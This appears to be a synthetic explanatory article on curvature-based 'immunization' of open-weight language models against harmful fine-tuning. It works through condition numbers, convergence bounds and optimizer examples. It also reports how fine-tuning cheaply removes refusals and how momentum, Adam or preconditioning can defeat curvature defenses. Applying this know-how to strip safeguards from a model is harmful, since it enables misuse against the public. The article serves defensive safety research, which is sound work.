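# The Hessian condition number and resistance to harmful fine-tuning

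## Fine-tuning, curvature and the aim of slowing harmful learning

The Hessian condition number measures how unevenly a function curves. It compares the function's sharpest curvature with its gentlest, and optimization researchers have long used it to bound how fast simple training methods approach a minimum. Since 2025, some AI safety researchers have tried to use that bound as a safeguard. They alter a model before its release so that its error on a harmful task curves very unevenly, hoping that anyone who later trains the model on that task will progress slowly.

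### Parameters, loss and one update

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The language models most common in this research have seven or eight billion of them. The symbol θ denotes the full list of a network's parameters.

Training tries to reduce the loss, L(θ), a single number that measures how badly the model does on a given set of examples. For a language model, the loss is usually low when the model gives high probability to the target text. Each dataset defines its own loss, so a model has one loss on French legal documents and another on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. The literature calls the second one the harmful loss.

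The gradient, ∇L(θ), lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of each update, and one update is called a step. In practice, people compute each gradient on a small batch of examples and mostly use variants of gradient descent such as Adam, which rescale the gradient separately for each parameter. Training is still usually measured in steps.

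Fine-tuning uses the same update rule as pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but starts from different parameters. In pretraining, a developer starts from random parameters and trains on trillions of words. Someone who fine-tunes the model starts from the pretrained parameters and trains on a much smaller dataset they choose. Nothing in the weights prevents them from updating the model further, but the developer does control the parameters they start from.

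### Curvature in two dimensions

The gradient gives the slope at the current point only. How far that slope remains a good guide depends on how quickly it changes, which is a matter of second derivatives. Take a loss with two parameters:

L(u, v) = 2.5u² + 4uv + 2.5v²

The function has a minimum of zero at u = v = 0. Its slopes with respect to u and v are 5u + 4v and 4u + 5v. Differentiating each slope with respect to u and then v gives the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5).

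The loss has a curvature of 5 along both the u and v axes. The curvature is 9 in the direction where u and v increase equally, and 1 in the direction where one increases as much as the other decreases. These two diagonals are the directions of greatest and least curvature. They are the Hessian's eigenvectors, or principal directions, and the curvatures along them are its eigenvalues. The surface looks like a trough that runs diagonally across the plane, with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. The condition number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, which is 9 here.

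Gradient descent starting from u = 1, v = 0, where the loss is 2.5, with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.225 in the first step but only to about 0.164 in the second. On a surface like this one, each step multiplies the remaining distance along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the eigenvalue. This factor is 0.1 along the steep diagonal and 0.9 along the shallow one, so one step removes nine tenths of the distance along the steep diagonal but only one tenth along the shallow one. A larger learning rate would speed up progress along the shallow diagonal, but at 0.25 the factor along the steep one becomes −1.25. Every step then overshoots the bottom and lands farther away on the other side, so the loss grows without limit.

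The Hessian of a model with eight billion parameters has eight billion rows and columns, which is too large to write out, but it means the same thing as in a smaller model. Grosse's University of Toronto lecture slides, *Taylor Approximations* (2021), report curvature in two directions for a small network that learns to reproduce its input. The curvature was about 1.36 in the direction that rescales all the weights and about 0.0004, some 3,000 times less, in the direction that rotates the network's internal representation. Grosse cautions that using the Hessian to explain gradient descent is mathematically justified only near an optimum, although it can give insight elsewhere. This matters here because the weights of a model that refuses harmful requests are not supposed to be near an optimum of the harmful loss.

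### Why refusals come out again

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights.

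Filters on a model's inputs and outputs do not help much, since whoever runs the model can switch them off. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights. Developers put it there by training the model to refuse, lowering the loss on examples in which a harmful request is followed by a refusal. But this training uses ordinary gradient steps, and further steps on examples in which the request is followed by a compliant answer push the same parameters the other way. The attacker may not even have to collect these examples because, as Tse and colleagues point out, the aligned model can generate them on request.

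The attacker also has little to teach the model, because models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining and refusal training mainly changes which response they give. In support of this reading, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a result in which filtering biohazard-related text out of the pretraining data made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning those capabilities through fine-tuning as baseline post-training methods did.

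In 2023, Yang and colleagues removed safety training with about 100 examples, and Lermen and colleagues did so in Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open model from Meta, for under $200 of compute, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Qi and colleagues found that even harmless data could weaken refusals. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) then set out what a successful defense would have to achieve, in terms of the attacker's training budget. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) linked immunization to the condition number of the Hessian. The attacks still work. A team led by Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI got past the safeguards of all 21 leading open-weight models it tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading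 open AI models*.

### A budget problem

Fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, given enough data and enough steps. Casper and colleagues conclude that a defense can at most make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". This difficulty is usually measured in training steps. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) formalize the aim in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. The defender may change the model once, before release, and tries to maximize the number of steps that training on unsafe data will need, without degrading the model's original performance. Their threat model excludes attackers who have the resources to train a model from scratch or to distill one, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. These alternatives limit how much protection a safeguard in the weights can provide, because an attacker can turn to them if they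 take fewer resources than fine-tuning the released model.

The defender has to protect more than the model's performance at release. People download open weights largely to adapt them, for instance to languages and professions that the developer neglected. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) therefore require that the model become harder to fine-tune toward harmful behavior but still adapt to benign tasks. The second requirement is the difficult one because it is easier to make a model slow to train on everything than on only one kind of data.

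Removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning is currently cheap. According to Casper and colleagues, a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently undone the best safety training and unlearning methods (unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a trained model). The best tamper-resistant methods hold for several hundred steps when people other than their inventors attack them, though inventors often report resistance to thousands of examples or more. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. On those figures, a hobbyist could still afford an attack if a defense multiplied its cost by ten. The same multiple would give more protection to the largest open models, which only well-resourced actors can serve and fine-tune at all.

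The number of steps also depends on the learning rate, which the attacker chooses. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, with no defense, until it scored above 60% on a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. This took about 93 steps at a learning rate of one millionth, and 10 steps at a rate thirty times higher. They ran the same attack on a model protected by TAR, a defense that trains against simulated attacks. At the lowest rate, the model scored 31% after 510 steps. At five times that rate, it crossed the 60% threshold in about 126 steps. An evaluation that tested only the lowest rate would have overstated the number of steps the attacker needed by a factor of at least four.

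### Slow, stuck or broken

Harmful fine-tuning can fall short of the attacker's goal in different ways, which papers in this field often count together. The model may reach the same harmful result more slowly, level off at a less harmful one, or be so damaged by the training that it no longer does anything well. Only the first outcome is strictly a difference in learning speed.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, provide the best data for telling them apart, because they took measurements throughout the attack. They applied six defenses to four open models, then fine-tuned each defended model for three passes through 9,000 harmful examples (3,375 steps). They repeated this at three learning rates, for a total of 72 defended runs, and measured harmfulness (on a scale from 0 to 1) and general capability at 21 points in each run. In all 72 runs, the model was more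 harmful at the end than at release.

On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. The defenses barely changed the final harmfulness, so any benefit can only have been a delay in reaching it. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so the delay was often slight.

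Zephyr-7B with a defense called VAA behaved quite differently from the other combinations. Its harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any of the three rates, but its capability score at release was only 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. It looks as if harmful learning leveled off at a low value, but it may only have been delayed beyond the end of the run, so Zloczower and colleagues do not claim that the protection would survive a longer attack.

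With the same defense, another model, Qwen3-8B, broke when fine-tuned at the highest learning rate. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, close to the score expected from guessing on a four-option test. The attacker ends up with a model that is somewhat harmful and mostly useless. Some defenses aim for this outcome, and for the developer it may be as good as slowing harmful learning, or better.

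For a theory about speed, however, the difference is large, and a single measure can hide it. Rosati and colleagues report the number of steps until a model either passes the 60% threshold or breaks down, which they define as a doubling of perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. At the highest learning rate in their comparison, the undefended Llama and the model with their own defense are both listed at 10 steps. The attack on the undefended model had succeeded, with a score of 61%, while the defended model had collapsed, with a score of about 20%. They mark the collapses, but the step count alone doesn't distinguish the two outcomes. Such a collapse resembles the two-parameter example at a learning rate of 0.25, where the problem was overshooting rather than slowness. The obvious response is to lower the learning rate, and the defense must then be judged by how slow training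 becomes at a rate that works.

Developers can measure the model only at release, whereas the attacker picks the data, the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of steps afterwards. The question is whether a number computed from the curvature of the harmful loss at the released weights can predict how many steps an attacker will need. To do that, it would have to rank models correctly under settings the attacker has not yet chosen, and stay informative as training moves the parameters away from the released weights.

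## The condition number and the narrow valley

Zheng and colleagues proposed the condition number of the harmful loss's Hessian as a measure of how hard a model is to fine-tune. The simplest definition covers a Hessian H whose eigenvalues are all positive, which mathematicians call positive definite:

κ(H) = λmax / λmin

Here λmax is the largest eigenvalue, also known as the sharpness, and λmin is the smallest. The condition number κ is never below 1. It depends on the shape of the loss surface but not its scale, because multiplying the whole loss by a constant multiplies both eigenvalues by the same factor and leaves κ unchanged.

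If some direction is perfectly flat, λmin is zero and the ratio is infinite. Zheng and colleagues avoid this with a more general definition, which works for any non-zero matrix S:

κ(S) = ‖S‖ ‖S†‖ = σmax / σmin

The σ's are singular values, the amounts by which a matrix stretches vectors along its principal directions. For a symmetric matrix such as a Hessian, they are the absolute values of the eigenvalues. The norm ‖S‖ is the largest singular value. S† is the pseudoinverse, a matrix that undoes S where possible and returns zero in the directions that S maps to zero. Its norm is 1/σmin, where σmin is the smallest nonzero singular value. For a positive definite Hessian, the two definitions agree.

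Under the general definition, the condition number κ can depend heavily on which eigenvalues count as zero. A Hessian with eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0 has a condition number of 100. Changing the zero to 0.000001 raises it to 100 million, although gradient descent would behave almost identically on the two surfaces over any practical number of steps. Comparing κ across large models therefore requires knowing which eigenvalues the researchers treated as zero. Singular values also ignore the sign of an eigenvalue, so a direction that curves downward counts the same as one that curves upward.

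### From a bowl to a valley

With two parameters and κ = 1, the loss surface is a round bowl. Its contour lines are circles, and the direction of steepest descent from any point leads straight to the minimum.

At κ = 10,000, moving a given distance from the minimum in the steep direction raises the loss 10,000 times as much as moving the same distance in the flat direction. The contour lines are ellipses whose ratio of length to width is √κ, so the valley is 100 times as long as it is wide. The direction of steepest descent is a poor guide to where the minimum lies, because at a point equally far from the minimum in both directions, the gradient's component across the valley is 10,000 times its component along the valley floor.

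Optimization researchers have many names for this shape, including ravine, trench and canal. Several recent studies have converged on the hypothesis that a neural network's loss surface resembles a river valley, with steep hills on both sides of a relatively flat floor that winds through parameter space. *Through the River* (2025), a paper on language-model pretraining, describes this hypothesis and measures progress by movement along the floor. If the hypothesis is right, developers already train language models successfully on surfaces of this kind.

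### Why the steepest direction limits the flattest

The link between κ and speed is exact when the loss is quadratic, meaning that its Hessian is the same everywhere. Such a loss has the form

L(θ) = L* + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

where θ* is the minimum and L* the loss there. Its gradient is H(θ − θ*). Substituting this into the update rule gives

θ_{t+1} − θ* = (I − ηH)(θ_t − θ*)

where t counts steps and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Along an eigenvector, H simply multiplies by the eigenvalue λ. If e_0 is the starting error along that eigenvector, the error after t steps is therefore

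e_t = (1 − ηλ)^t e_0

Each eigenvector has its own factor, and the error along one has no effect on the others. The excess loss is the sum of ½λ(1 − ηλ)^{2t} e_0² over all eigenvectors.

For the errors to shrink, every factor 1 − ηλ must lie between −1 and 1. All the eigenvalues are positive, so the upper limit is no obstacle. The lower one requires η to be less than 2/λ for every eigenvalue, and the largest eigenvalue gives the strictest condition:

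η < 2/λmax

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the threshold with a quadratic whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1. The threshold learning rate is then 0.1, so gradient descent converges at 0.09 and diverges at 0.11.

Gradient descent uses the same learning rate η in every direction. A constant η must stay below 2/λmax to be stable, so ηλmin, the fraction of the error removed per step in the flattest direction, must stay below 2λmin/λmax = 2/κ. At κ = 10,000, each step removes less than 0.02% of the error in that direction.

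The best constant learning rate follows from the same factors. The slowest direction determines the eventual speed, so the aim is to make the largest factor, ignoring signs, as small as possible. Raising η from zero at first shrinks all the factors. Past 1/λmax, the factor in the steepest direction becomes negative and starts growing in size, while the one in the flattest direction is still shrinking. The optimum is where the two are equal in size:

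ηλmax − 1 = 1 − ηλmin, so η = 2/(λmax + λmin)

At this learning rate, both factors have the size

(λmax − λmin)/(λmax + λmin) = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1)

A smaller η would slow convergence along the flattest direction, and a larger one would slow it along the steepest. *Why Momentum Really Works*, an interactive article on optimization, derives the same formula and calls the condition number a direct measure of "pathological curvature".

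### A valley with κ = 100

Take the loss

L(x, y) = ½(100x² + y²)

The loss f(x, y) = 50x² + ½y² has its minimum at x = y = 0. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 100 and 1, so the limit on the learning rate is 0.02. At half that limit, η = 0.01, each step multiplies the x error by 0 and the y error by 0.99. The first step removes the x error completely, but the y error takes about 458 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value, since 0.99^458 is about 0.01.

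The best constant learning rate is 2/101, or about 0.0198. Both errors then shrink by about 2% per step, so they take about 230 steps to fall to 1% of their starting values. If the two curvatures were equal, a single step would reach the minimum.

The same calculation gives the number of steps for other condition numbers:

| κ | Length of valley ÷ width | Steps to cut the flat error to 1%, η = 1/λmax | Steps with the best constant η |
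|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 39 | 21 |
| 100 | 10 | 458 | 230 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 46,000 | about 23,000 |

For large κ, the step count at η = 1/λmax is close to κ times the natural logarithm of the desired reduction factor. Doubling κ doubles the number of steps. Tightening the target from 1% to 0.01% also only doubles it.

These figures measure the remaining distance, and the loss can fall in a very different pattern. Starting from x = 1, y = 1, the loss is 50.5. With η = 0.01, one step cuts it by 99%, to 0.49, and each later step cuts it by only about 2%. The theoretically optimal learning rate does much worse at first, with a loss of 48.5 after one step and about 34 after ten. It doesn't overtake the smaller rate until step 232, when both losses are below 0.005. *Why Momentum Really Works* warns that optimal settings of this kind give the fastest eventual rate but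 not necessarily the fastest convergence. An attacker who wants a low harmful loss soon and doesn't need the exact minimum may well do better with a learning rate other than the one the formula gives.

Close to the stability limit, the path zigzags. With η = 0.0195 and the same starting point, the first step moves x by 1.95, across the valley and almost as far up the other side, while y moves by 0.0195. Over the first three steps, x goes from 1 to −0.95, 0.90 and −0.86, while y goes from 1 to 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94. Nearly all the movement is across the valley rather than along its floor. At η = 0.02, x alternates between 1 and −1 forever, and at η = 0.021 each swing is 10% wider than the one before.

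### The standard bound

Few losses are quadratic, and papers on immunization usually cite a theorem that covers a wider class of functions. It has two conditions on the loss. One is strong convexity: at every point, every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least some positive number α. The other is smoothness, which means that no eigenvalue exceeds some number β anywhere. With κ = β/α and a constant learning rate of 1/β, gradient descent satisfies

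‖θ_t − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t ‖θ_0 − θ*‖²

The left side is the squared distance to the optimum after t steps. The proof in *Convex Optimization* (2014), a textbook treatment, starts by writing out the squared distance after one more step:

‖θ_{t+1} − θ*‖² = ‖θ_t − θ*‖² − (2/β) ∇L(θ_t)·(θ_t − θ*) + (1/β²) ‖∇L(θ_t)‖²

The middle term is the reduction in squared distance from moving toward the optimum, and the last term is the increase from overshooting. Strong convexity and smoothness ensure that the reduction exceeds the increase by at least α/β times the current squared distance. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − α/β of the squared distance, and applying this t times gives the bound.

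A smaller learning rate weakens the guarantee. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) gives the convergence factor as 1 − ηα for any constant learning rate η up to 1/β, so when κ is large, an attacker who trains at a tenth of 1/β needs about ten times as many steps for the same guarantee.

The bound is also pessimistic for the valley with κ = 100. It guarantees that the distance falls to 1% within about 916 steps, but the actual number at the same learning rate is 458. A learning rate of 2/(α + β) gives a better guarantee: each step multiplies the squared distance by at most ((κ − 1)/(κ + 1))². The lecture slides *Gradient methods (unconstrained case)* present this as a generalization of the quadratic result to all strongly convex and smooth functions.

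The κ in the theorem also differs from the κ someone might measure in a released model. The theorem's κ is the ratio of the largest curvature anywhere on the loss surface to the smallest, whereas the measured κ is the same ratio at a single point, the released weights. The two are equal for a quadratic loss. For other strongly convex losses, the measured κ can be smaller, because the largest and smallest curvatures may occur elsewhere on the surface.

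The main difficulty for a defender is that the inequality limits how slow gradient descent can be, when a defender needs a limit on how fast it can be. Nguyen and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work on immunization, arguing that a bound that decreases slowly does not imply that the model learns slowly. They call a large condition number "necessary but not sufficient" for slow convergence. It is necessary under the theorem's conditions, since a small κ guarantees quick convergence at a well-chosen learning rate. But in the valley with κ = 100, gradient descent starting from x = 1, y = 0 with η = 0.01 reaches the minimum in one step while the bound still holds, so a large κ is not sufficient.

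The figure of 230 steps also depends on keeping the learning rate constant. On ½(100x² + y²), someone who knows both eigenvalues can reach the minimum in two steps, using η = 0.01 to remove the x error and then η = 1 to remove the y error. The second learning rate is 50 times the stability limit, but this does no harm because no x error is left to magnify. The method is fragile because any remaining x error would grow 99-fold, and a surface with thousands of different curvatures would need a more careful schedule.

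Such schedules exist. A constant learning rate of 1/β needs on the order of κ steps to reach a given relative accuracy. Altschuler and Parrilo's "silver" schedule, which places occasional large steps between runs of smaller ones, needs on the order of κ^0.786. Jeong and Hong (2026), in *Silver rate is sharp for gradient descent*, proved that no schedule fixed in advance, knowing α and β but not the particular function, can achieve a better exponent across all strongly convex and smooth functions. If the loss is quadratic, varying the learning rate can reduce the number of steps to the order of √κ, which momentum also achieves for strongly convex and smooth functions in general.

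At κ = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, these orders are 10,000, about 1,400 and 100. The condition number still matters for the faster methods, since raising κ a hundredfold multiplies even √κ by ten. But an estimate based on a constant learning rate could considerably overstate the attacker's work. The lower bounds are again worst cases. Each schedule is slow on some function with the given κ, but a particular harmful loss may not be such a function.

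### The argument for resistance

With the mathematics in place, the case for using curvature as a safeguard comes down to a short argument:

1. The harmful loss has a large condition number at the released weights, and it stays large as training moves the weights.
2. The attacker uses gradient descent with a constant learning rate that is stable in the steepest direction.
3. The model cannot become harmful enough for the attacker's purposes without moving a long way in the flat directions.
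4. Therefore harmful learning is slow, and the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to κ.

On a quadratic loss, a large κ does slow training, because the error in the flattest direction shrinks by at most a fraction 2/κ per step. This appeals to defenders because the same weights could in principle have a large κ on harmful data and a small κ on the data ordinary users care about.

Rosati and colleagues argue from sharpness alone that larger curvature forces the attacker to use a smaller learning rate and therefore take more steps. They chose curvature after considering two other ways to slow training. A defender could trap the optimizer in a poor local minimum, but such minima are hard to find and may not exist, and adding noise to the updates can help an attacker escape them. The defender could also move the weights far from any harmful solution, but pretrained weights already lie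 close to good solutions for most tasks, and attempts to increase the distance have not worked well.

In the quadratic case, greater sharpness slows the attacker only if the flat directions do not become steeper too. The loss ½(10,000x² + 100y²) is 100 times as sharp as the earlier example but has the same condition number, so an attacker who divides the learning rate by 100 follows the same path in the same 458 steps. Raising λmax while keeping λmin fixed helps the defender, as does lowering λmin.

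The premise about the optimizer is false for most attackers, who use Adam or a similar method and can easily add momentum or preconditioning. Resistance therefore depends on how much of the slowdown remains when they do. The condition number also may not stay large, because a network's Hessian, unlike a quadratic's, changes with the weights.

κ contains no information about where training starts, so the premise about flat directions is easy to overlook. On ½(100x² + y²), the points (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) have the same Hessian and the same loss, 50.5. With η = 0.01, gradient descent from the first point removes 99% of the loss in one step. Starting from the second point, removing 99% takes 229 steps, because almost all of the loss comes from the flat direction. An attacker who only wants to undo refusal training, and has little new knowledge to teach the model, might be closer to the first case.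 If so, the model could become harmful within a few steps, before training has moved far along the valley.

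## What the condition number leaves out

Minimizing ½(100x² + y²) can take one step or more than 200, depending only on the starting point, although κ is 100 everywhere. Other factors can change the speed just as much without changing κ, including the eigenvalues between the largest and the smallest and the attacker's choice of optimizer. κ also depends on the coordinates in which the function is written, so it can change while the function stays the same.

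### Where the excess loss sits

For a quadratic loss, a short formula gives the part of the excess loss that belongs to each eigenvector. Let g be the gradient at the current point and ⟨u_i, g⟩ its component along u_i, the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_i. That component equals λ_i times the remaining error in the same direction, so the error is ⟨u_i, g⟩/λ_i. Substituting it into ½λ_i × error² and adding up the directions gives

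L(θ) − L* = Σ ⟨u_i, g⟩² / (2λ_i)

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* to find which directions account for a small language model's excess loss.

At (1, 1) the gradient is (100, 1). The steep direction accounts for 100²/200 = 50 units of loss, and the flat direction for 1²/2 = 0.5. At (0.1, 10) the total loss is also 50.5, but the gradient is (10, 10), so the steep direction accounts for 10²/200 = 0.5 and the flat direction for 10²/2 = 50. The flat direction has 99% of the loss despite the equal gradient components, because the formula divides each squared component by twice its eigenvalue.

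Each term of the excess harmful loss shrinks at its own rate, and the starting point determines its initial size. When the learning rate is a given fraction of the stability limit, κ determines how fast the slowest term shrinks but not how large it is. Suppose that 95% of the excess loss lies in steep directions and the attacker wants to remove only 90% of the total. The slow terms then hardly affect how long the attack takes, even if they barely shrink at all.

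A tutorial by the computer scientist Jonathan Shewchuk identifies the bad starting points for steepest descent, a version of gradient descent that chooses the best step length at each step. If the error lies entirely along one eigenvector, steepest descent reaches the minimum in a single step, whatever κ is. With two eigenvalues, the worst start has an error along the flat direction κ times as large as the error along the steep one. The point (0.1, 10) has exactly this ratio. From there the loss falls by about 4% per step, and every later point has the same ratio. Such a bad start is possible only when κ is large, and Shewchuk notes that steepest descent is usually at its worst when κ is large. But the eigenvalues alone don't determine whether a released model starts at such a point on a harmful dataset.

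### The eigenvalues in between

Two Hessians with the same largest and smallest eigenvalues have the same κ, even if all their other eigenvalues differ. For example, gradient descent might start at a distance of 1 from the minimum along every eigenvector, with η = 0.01, on a loss with 100 parameters and κ = 100. If one eigenvalue is 100 and the other 99 are 1, it needs 195 steps to remove 99% of the loss. If 99 eigenvalues are 100 and one is 1, the first step removes 99.99%.

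The difference can be larger for methods that adapt to the spectrum (the full set of eigenvalues). The standard example is conjugate gradient, which minimizes a quadratic by choosing each new direction to preserve the progress made along earlier ones. After k steps of either method, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is the starting error times p(λ), where p is a polynomial of degree k that equals 1 at zero. Gradient descent with a constant learning rate can only use (1 − ηλ)^k, while conjugate gradient uses the polynomial of that degree that gives the lowest loss.

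In exact arithmetic, conjugate gradient needs at most as many steps as the Hessian has distinct eigenvalues. If the only eigenvalues are 100 and 1, the polynomial (1 − λ/100)(1 − λ) is zero at both, so conjugate gradient finishes in two steps, even with billions of parameters. Gradient descent could also finish in two steps with learning rates of 0.01 and 1, but someone would have to know the eigenvalues to choose those rates, and conjugate gradient doesn't require them. A Hessian with eigenvalues 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 has the same κ, but an exact solution can take 100 steps.

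The usual bound for conjugate gradient depends only on κ, so it is the same for these cases. After k steps, the error, measured by the square root of the excess loss, is at most 2((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))^k times its starting value. For κ = 100, this guarantees an error below 1% of its starting value after 27 steps, whether the number of steps actually needed is 2 or close to 27. *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions* (2024), a handbook on this family of methods, describes bounds based on the condition number as typically pessimistic.

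Carson, Liesen and Strakoš (2022), in *Towards understanding CG and GMRES through examples*, ran conjugate gradient on three matrices, each with 30 eigenvalues between 0.1 and 1,000. It converged fastest when the eigenvalues crowded toward the upper end, much more slowly when they crowded toward the lower end, and slowest when they were evenly spaced. They also compared a problem with κ = 100,000 to a rescaled version with κ = 10. The rescaled version needed three times as many steps to reach a relative error of one part in 100 million, but it did well when an error of about 1% was enough. An attacker probably wants accuracy closer to the 1% level, so this comparison is weaker evidence against κ than it first appears.

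They also tried three rescalings of a discretized differential equation, with condition numbers of about 431, 160 and 16. The one with 160 was the fastest. A simpler rule about clusters of eigenvalues can't replace κ either. Conjugate gradient made no progress in ten steps on a problem with ten tight clusters crowded toward the lower end of the range, although it nearly solved two other ten-cluster problems in the same number of steps.

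An obvious way to increase κ is to raise a few eigenvalues far above the rest. *Conjugate gradient methods for high-dimensional GLMMs* (2024), a paper on fitting statistical models, explains that conjugate gradient deals with such outliers in a few steps and then proceeds as if they were absent. Its speed then depends on an "effective" condition number, computed from the remaining eigenvalues. If a defender raised three eigenvalues to 10,000 and left the rest between 1 and 10, κ would be 10,000 but the effective condition number would be only 10. Carson and colleagues found that rounding errors noticeably delay convergence when there are a few large outliers, which weakens this result somewhat.

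Fine-tuning a language model is not a fixed quadratic problem, and the gradients are noisy, so an attacker is unlikely to run textbook conjugate gradient. The method is still a useful benchmark for a defender because it shows how much of the apparent difficulty comes from the optimizer rather than the loss surface.

### The optimizer

Momentum is a much smaller change to gradient descent. The optimizer keeps a running sum z of past gradients and moves along that sum instead of the latest gradient:

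z_new = βz + ∇L(θ), θ_new = θ − ηz_new

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade. In a narrow valley, the gradients across the valley keep changing sign and partly cancel, while the gradients along the floor all point the same way and add up. *Why Momentum Really Works* derives the best constant settings for a quadratic:

η = (2/(√λmax + √λmin))², β = ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))²

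The eventual factor per step is then (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1), which is the gradient descent formula with √κ in place of κ. For κ = 100 the factor is 9/11, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 23 steps instead of 230. For κ = 10,000 it takes about 230 instead of 23,000.

These figures describe the eventual rate, and a run that starts with no accumulated momentum takes longer. From (1, 1) with the settings above, the x error first swings from 1 to −2.3 and then to 3.1, and it takes 45 steps to fall below 1%. Gradient noise also reduces momentum's advantage. Momentum still helps a lot early in training, while the gradient is larger than the noise in it, but it helps less once the noise dominates. Harmful fine-tuning is short, so much of it may fall in the early phase.

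Newton's method removes the dependence on κ altogether. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian:

θ_new = θ − H⁻¹∇L(θ)

On a quadratic the gradient is H(θ − θ*), so Newton's update subtracts θ − θ* and reaches the minimum in one step. At (1, 1) in the example, it divides the gradient (100, 1) by the curvatures 100 and 1 and subtracts the result, (1, 1). Nobody can invert the full Hessian of an eight-billion-parameter model, so Newton's method matters here mainly as a limiting case.

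Preconditioning lies between these extremes. It replaces H⁻¹ with the inverse of a matrix P that resembles the Hessian but is easy to invert, so the speed depends on the curvature of P⁻¹H instead of H. In Shewchuk's description, a preconditioner is meant to stretch the bowl to make it more spherical. The perfect choice is P = H, which gives κ = 1, but applying it amounts to solving the original problem. The simplest choice keeps only the Hessian's diagonal, which in Shewchuk's two-variable example lowers κ only from 3.5 to about 2.8.

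The benefit of a diagonal preconditioner depends on the valley's direction relative to the parameter axes. The valley of ½(100x² + y²) runs along the y axis, and dividing by the Hessian's diagonal entries, 100 and 1, turns it into a round bowl. The Hessian with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) has a valley that runs diagonally. Its diagonal entries are equal, so dividing by them shrinks every curvature by the same factor and leaves κ at 9.

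Adam is a diagonal method too, but it does not measure curvature. For each parameter, it keeps a running average ν of the squared gradient and divides the update by √ν + ε, with ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It also averages past gradients, much as momentum does. Meterez and colleagues write Adam's preconditioner as P = diag(√ν + ε) and note that the preconditioned Hessian P⁻¹H governs Adam, while the raw Hessian H governs plain gradient descent. The formula for excess loss still holds for Adam with the symmetric form P^(−½)HP^(−½) in place of H and P^(−½)g in place of the gradient g.

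Because ν comes from gradients, the effective condition number under Adam can depend on the starting point, even in the same valley. At (1, 1) the first gradient is (100, 1), so ignoring ε, P has diagonal entries 100 and 1, and P⁻¹H has κ = 1. At (0.1, 10) the first gradient is (10, 10), so both entries of P are 10 and κ is still 100. The preconditioner then changes as new gradients arrive. A defender who measures only the raw Hessian is measuring the curvature for plain gradient descent, which most attackers do not use. How much Adam flattens the curvature of a language model has to be measured.

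### The same function in other coordinates

Substituting x = z/10 turns the loss ½(100x² + y²) into ½(z² + y²), and κ falls from 100 to 1. The substitution only relabels the points, so every pair (x, y) has a counterpart (z, y) with the same loss. But gradient descent on z and y with η = 1 reaches the minimum in one step from any starting point.

This change of variable is equivalent to preconditioning. A gradient step in z with learning rate η changes x by the same amount as a gradient step in x with learning rate η/100. More generally, if θ = Aφ for an invertible matrix A, the Hessian with respect to φ is AᵀHA, and choosing A = H^(−½) makes all its eigenvalues 1.

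For the original function, with κ = 100 in x and y throughout, the number of steps needed to remove 99% of the loss varies widely:

| Method | Start at (1, 1) | Start at (0.1, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, η = 0.01 | 1 | 229 |
| Gradient descent, best constant η | 116 | 116 |
| Momentum, settings from the formula | 32 | 21 |
| Conjugate gradient | 1 | 2 |
| Newton's method | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient descent on z and y, η = 1 | 1 | 1 |

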